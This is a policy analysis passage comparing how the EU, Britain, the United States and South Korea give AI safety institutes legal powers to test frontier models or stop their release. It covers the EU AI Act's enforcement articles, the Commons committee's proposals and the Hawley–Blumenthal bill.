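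Burnham has little time to win support. The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing a *Politico* report of 4 December, describes a plan that has four principles of oversight and must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. It calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain may settle for a smaller group if the whole G20 can't agree. A smaller group could adopt strong wording more easily, but without the United States it would lack the government with the most influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

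The British government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. A Commons committee has also called for evidence on an international convention on AI. Unlike any summit text so far, a convention would be a treaty and could bind the countries that ratified it. Britain, the United States and the EU signed one from the Council of Europe in September 2024. That treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but doesn't require anyone to let an institute test a frontier model.

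## Should the institutes have legal power to demand tests or stop a release?

No international agreement gives an institute the right to test a frontier model, so that right has to come from national or EU law. The EU AI Office is the only member of the International Network that has this right. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, fine the developer and order the model off the European market, though its known actions so far are requests for information. Britain and the United States have debated similar powers for their institutes without granting them. The case for a right of access is fairly strong, because events in September 2026 showed how easily voluntary access can stop. Letting the same testers stop a release is harder to justify, since developers would then have a reason to tell them less.

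### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

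The enforcement powers build on one another, and Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, lists the articles behind them:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through an interface or to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests.
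3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is enough to earn a fine.

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion under EU law, compared with about $20,000 under the Korean act. It could challenge the EU fine in the Court of Justice.

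*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the act doesn't require a license, so a developer can launch without the office's approval. The office must then decide whether it has grounds to intervene. This makes the European system less like drug approval than critics often suggest.

The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change the timetable for these powers. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. From 2 December 2026, they also ban systems that generate sexually explicit content about people without their consent.

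### Four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. As of early December, no fine or recall was known to have followed.

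The whistleblower channel may matter more than the fines, because the office can't investigate what it doesn't know about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

Staffing also limits the office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI has about three times as many technical staff but no legal powers. The European unit can hire outside experts, but it still needs enough experts of its own to choose the right tests and defend the results in court against a company that knows the model far better.

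### Britain's lapsed plan

Labour took office in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. According to a briefing by ControlAI, a British campaign group, Peter Kyle promised to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The government also promised to turn the institute into a statutory body. Keir Starmer's plan would have required testing before launch, but it lapsed in 2026 without becoming law.

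Parliamentarians kept asking for a replacement. In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, and its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), treats the lack of testing by regulators before sale as one weakness among many.

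### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed demand in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee had begun its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from UK AISI and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

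The committee found ten gaps in British law. Five of them bear directly on testing:

- nobody has a statutory power to get access to a model;
- nobody independent has to verify a developer's claims about safety;
- developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release;
- the government can't restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

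A sixth gap concerns what happens before release, where the committee wants controls on how companies train new models and use them internally. Such controls would address a danger that a test before launch misses. UK AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham in late November that companies now use AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage Burnham read to MPs, in which the directors wrote that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". A company could use such a model for months before selling it, so a right of access that began only at launch would come too late.

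The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, to handle enforcement. It attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and skilled staff, and wants to protect both. An engineer who joined to study new models may not want to spend a year preparing a case against OpenAI, and OpenAI's engineers may not want to discuss an unfinished safeguard with someone who is. But the committee found that cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about a risk. A separate regulator would deal with those disagreements without turning the institute's staff into inspectors.

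Separation also fits the committee's view that the government, answering to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. A tester can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but choosing the acceptable failure rate means weighing lives against benefits, and voters can't remove a tester who chooses badly.

The committee argues that its plan would help growth because trust speeds adoption. It also cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure is for AI in general, so it doesn't show how much a testing law would contribute.

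### The government's answer

By convention the government has two months to reply to a committee, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. Ministers' statements so far have been mixed. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers manage risks well. He added that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Burnham's principles echoed the report.

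Six days later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected the report's central idea. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Reynolds thought a legal duty to test before release would be counterproductive. Constantin also cites a *Guardian* report that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. The two men's positions are compatible if Burnham wants independent checks by international agreement, with companies taking part voluntarily until then.

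Yet the same government was already seeking some legal power over AI developers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power for ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalize those that refuse.

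Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. That is a reasonable complaint about any clause that leaves the important details to ministers. But the power would depend on a model being a critical supplier to an essential service. An energy company, for example, would normally have to be using the model already, so the clause would do little to get models tested before release.

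### The American bills

American bills fall into two groups. Those in the first would give the US center a legal basis but no power over companies. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 was in this group, and so is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which came before the House in 2026. Such a law would make the center harder to close, but a developer could still refuse a test.

The other group would make evaluation compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that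 released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

As introduced, the bill would make participation in the testing program a condition of release, but it would not require a model to pass. It would also require the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, which could propose licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The demand for model weights is the bill's most questionable feature, since testers can do most of their work without a copy.

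The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had opposed even a voluntary institute. Neither the Hawley and Blumenthal bill nor the 2026 House bill had become law by early December. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal falls between the two groups because it would make tests compulsory but would not let the US center block a release. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not give government testers a right of access.

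### Three designs compared

The proposals use three designs, and the third has two versions, depending on whether the same body both tests and enforces.

| Design | Examples | Candor | Independence from developers | Effect on competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tester | UK AISI, US center | High while relations are good | Weak, because access can stop | Days of testing at most so far |
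| Tester with a right of access only | OpenAI's plan; the Hawley and Blumenthal bill as introduced | Fairly high, since a bad result carries no penalty | Stronger | Small if the law sets a deadline |
| Tester joined to an enforcer | EU AI Office; ControlAI's plan for UK AISI | Lower, with lawyers involved | Strong | Rare but large losses if the enforcer stops a model |
| Tester separate from an enforcer | South Korea; the Commons committee's plan | Depends on what the tester must pass on | Strong if the tester has its own right of access | As above, plus the cost of dealing with two bodies |

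When testing is voluntary, developers share things that no law could easily extract, such as the prototype safeguards OpenAI showed UK AISI in 2025. A statute that requires a company to open a finished model to testers still can't make its engineers mention the weaknesses that worry them. But voluntary testing depends on goodwill. Kanishka Narayan's October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, describes weeks of work with the companies and Washington "to retain access" to new models.

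A right of access alone would let the institute publish an embarrassing result without the developer being able to refuse the next test, which is the developer's main threat. Developers would still have some reason to be open, because the institute could help them fix a flaw but couldn't punish them for having it. This design is weak when a test finds a serious danger and the developer launches anyway. The institute could then warn the public, which might be enough to stop a company with cautious customers but would do little to stop one that wanted to publish its model's weights.

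Combining the tester and the enforcer in one body closes that gap. ControlAI wants UK AISI to set and enforce safety standards, which would also keep scarce experts in one place. But suppose that mentioning a possible flaw raises a developer's chance of a maximum European fine by one percentage point. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the expected cost is $15 million, so its lawyers will want to read every message before it goes out.

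Aviation offers some evidence that people are warier of reporting mistakes to a body that can punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licenses, invited pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA normally waives penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report within ten days. The scheme has since received more than two million reports.

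The anonymity in that solution won't transfer to AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but a regulator that hears of a flaw in a leading model can probably guess who made it. A separate British regulator would therefore protect candor only if the law limited what UK AISI had to tell it. For example, the institute could keep ordinary flaws confidential while the developer fixed them, and refer a model to the regulator only if it crossed a danger threshold that ministers had published in advance. Everyone would then know which conversations could lead to enforcement.

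Legal powers alone do not protect a tester from its own government. The White House told the US center to pause its public reports, and it could do the same to a center with a right of access unless the law also required publication. There is another problem if the same body both tests models and decides whether they can stay on the market. It would embarrass itself by finding a model dangerous after allowing it to stay, whereas separate testers would have no earlier decision to defend.

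The power to stop a release affects competitiveness much more than the power to test. A right of access with a fixed deadline puts a known limit on delay. A stop order could last for weeks, and investors would have to allow for that possibility even if the regulator never issued one. Developers face that risk even without a law, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A statute that made any stop order subject to a test, stated reasons, a time limit and an appeal could give developers more certainty than they have now.

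### Companies that Britain can't reach

Britain's problem is that, as the Commons committee acknowledges, most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with cars and medicines, and such a law would have helped in September, when Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale in Britain before UK AISI could test it. But it would also have left Anthropic choosing between British law and a White House request. The company's safest choice would have been to delay its British launch, and British banks and hospitals would have waited for a model that their American competitors, and some attackers, already had.

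Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, which found that developers were already delaying or withholding 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law on testing models, so such a law can't explain the 7% there. Other rules, such as those on privacy, and ordinary business decisions may each explain part of it. If Britain is a fair comparison, the EU's extra burden accounts for about four in every hundred releases, and the AI Act is only one possible cause of those. The research also can't show what happens now that the Commission can enforce the act.

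This is less of a risk for the EU. It has roughly 450 million people, more than six times as many as Britain, so a developer loses much more by staying away. Reynolds's worry that Britain would have rules but nobody to regulate is therefore reasonable, though he gave no evidence that a developer had threatened to leave over a right of access. Developers would also accept a demand for a week of testing much more easily than a power to order a recall.

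None of the designs deals well with models that developers publish for anyone to download. An order to withdraw one could stop British companies from selling services built on it, but copies of the model would stay in circulation. The committee notes that Chinese developers are publishing more and more of these models, and that their low price will probably speed their spread. A strict British law could therefore delay a law-abiding hospital's access to Claude or GPT without stopping criminals from downloading Chinese models.
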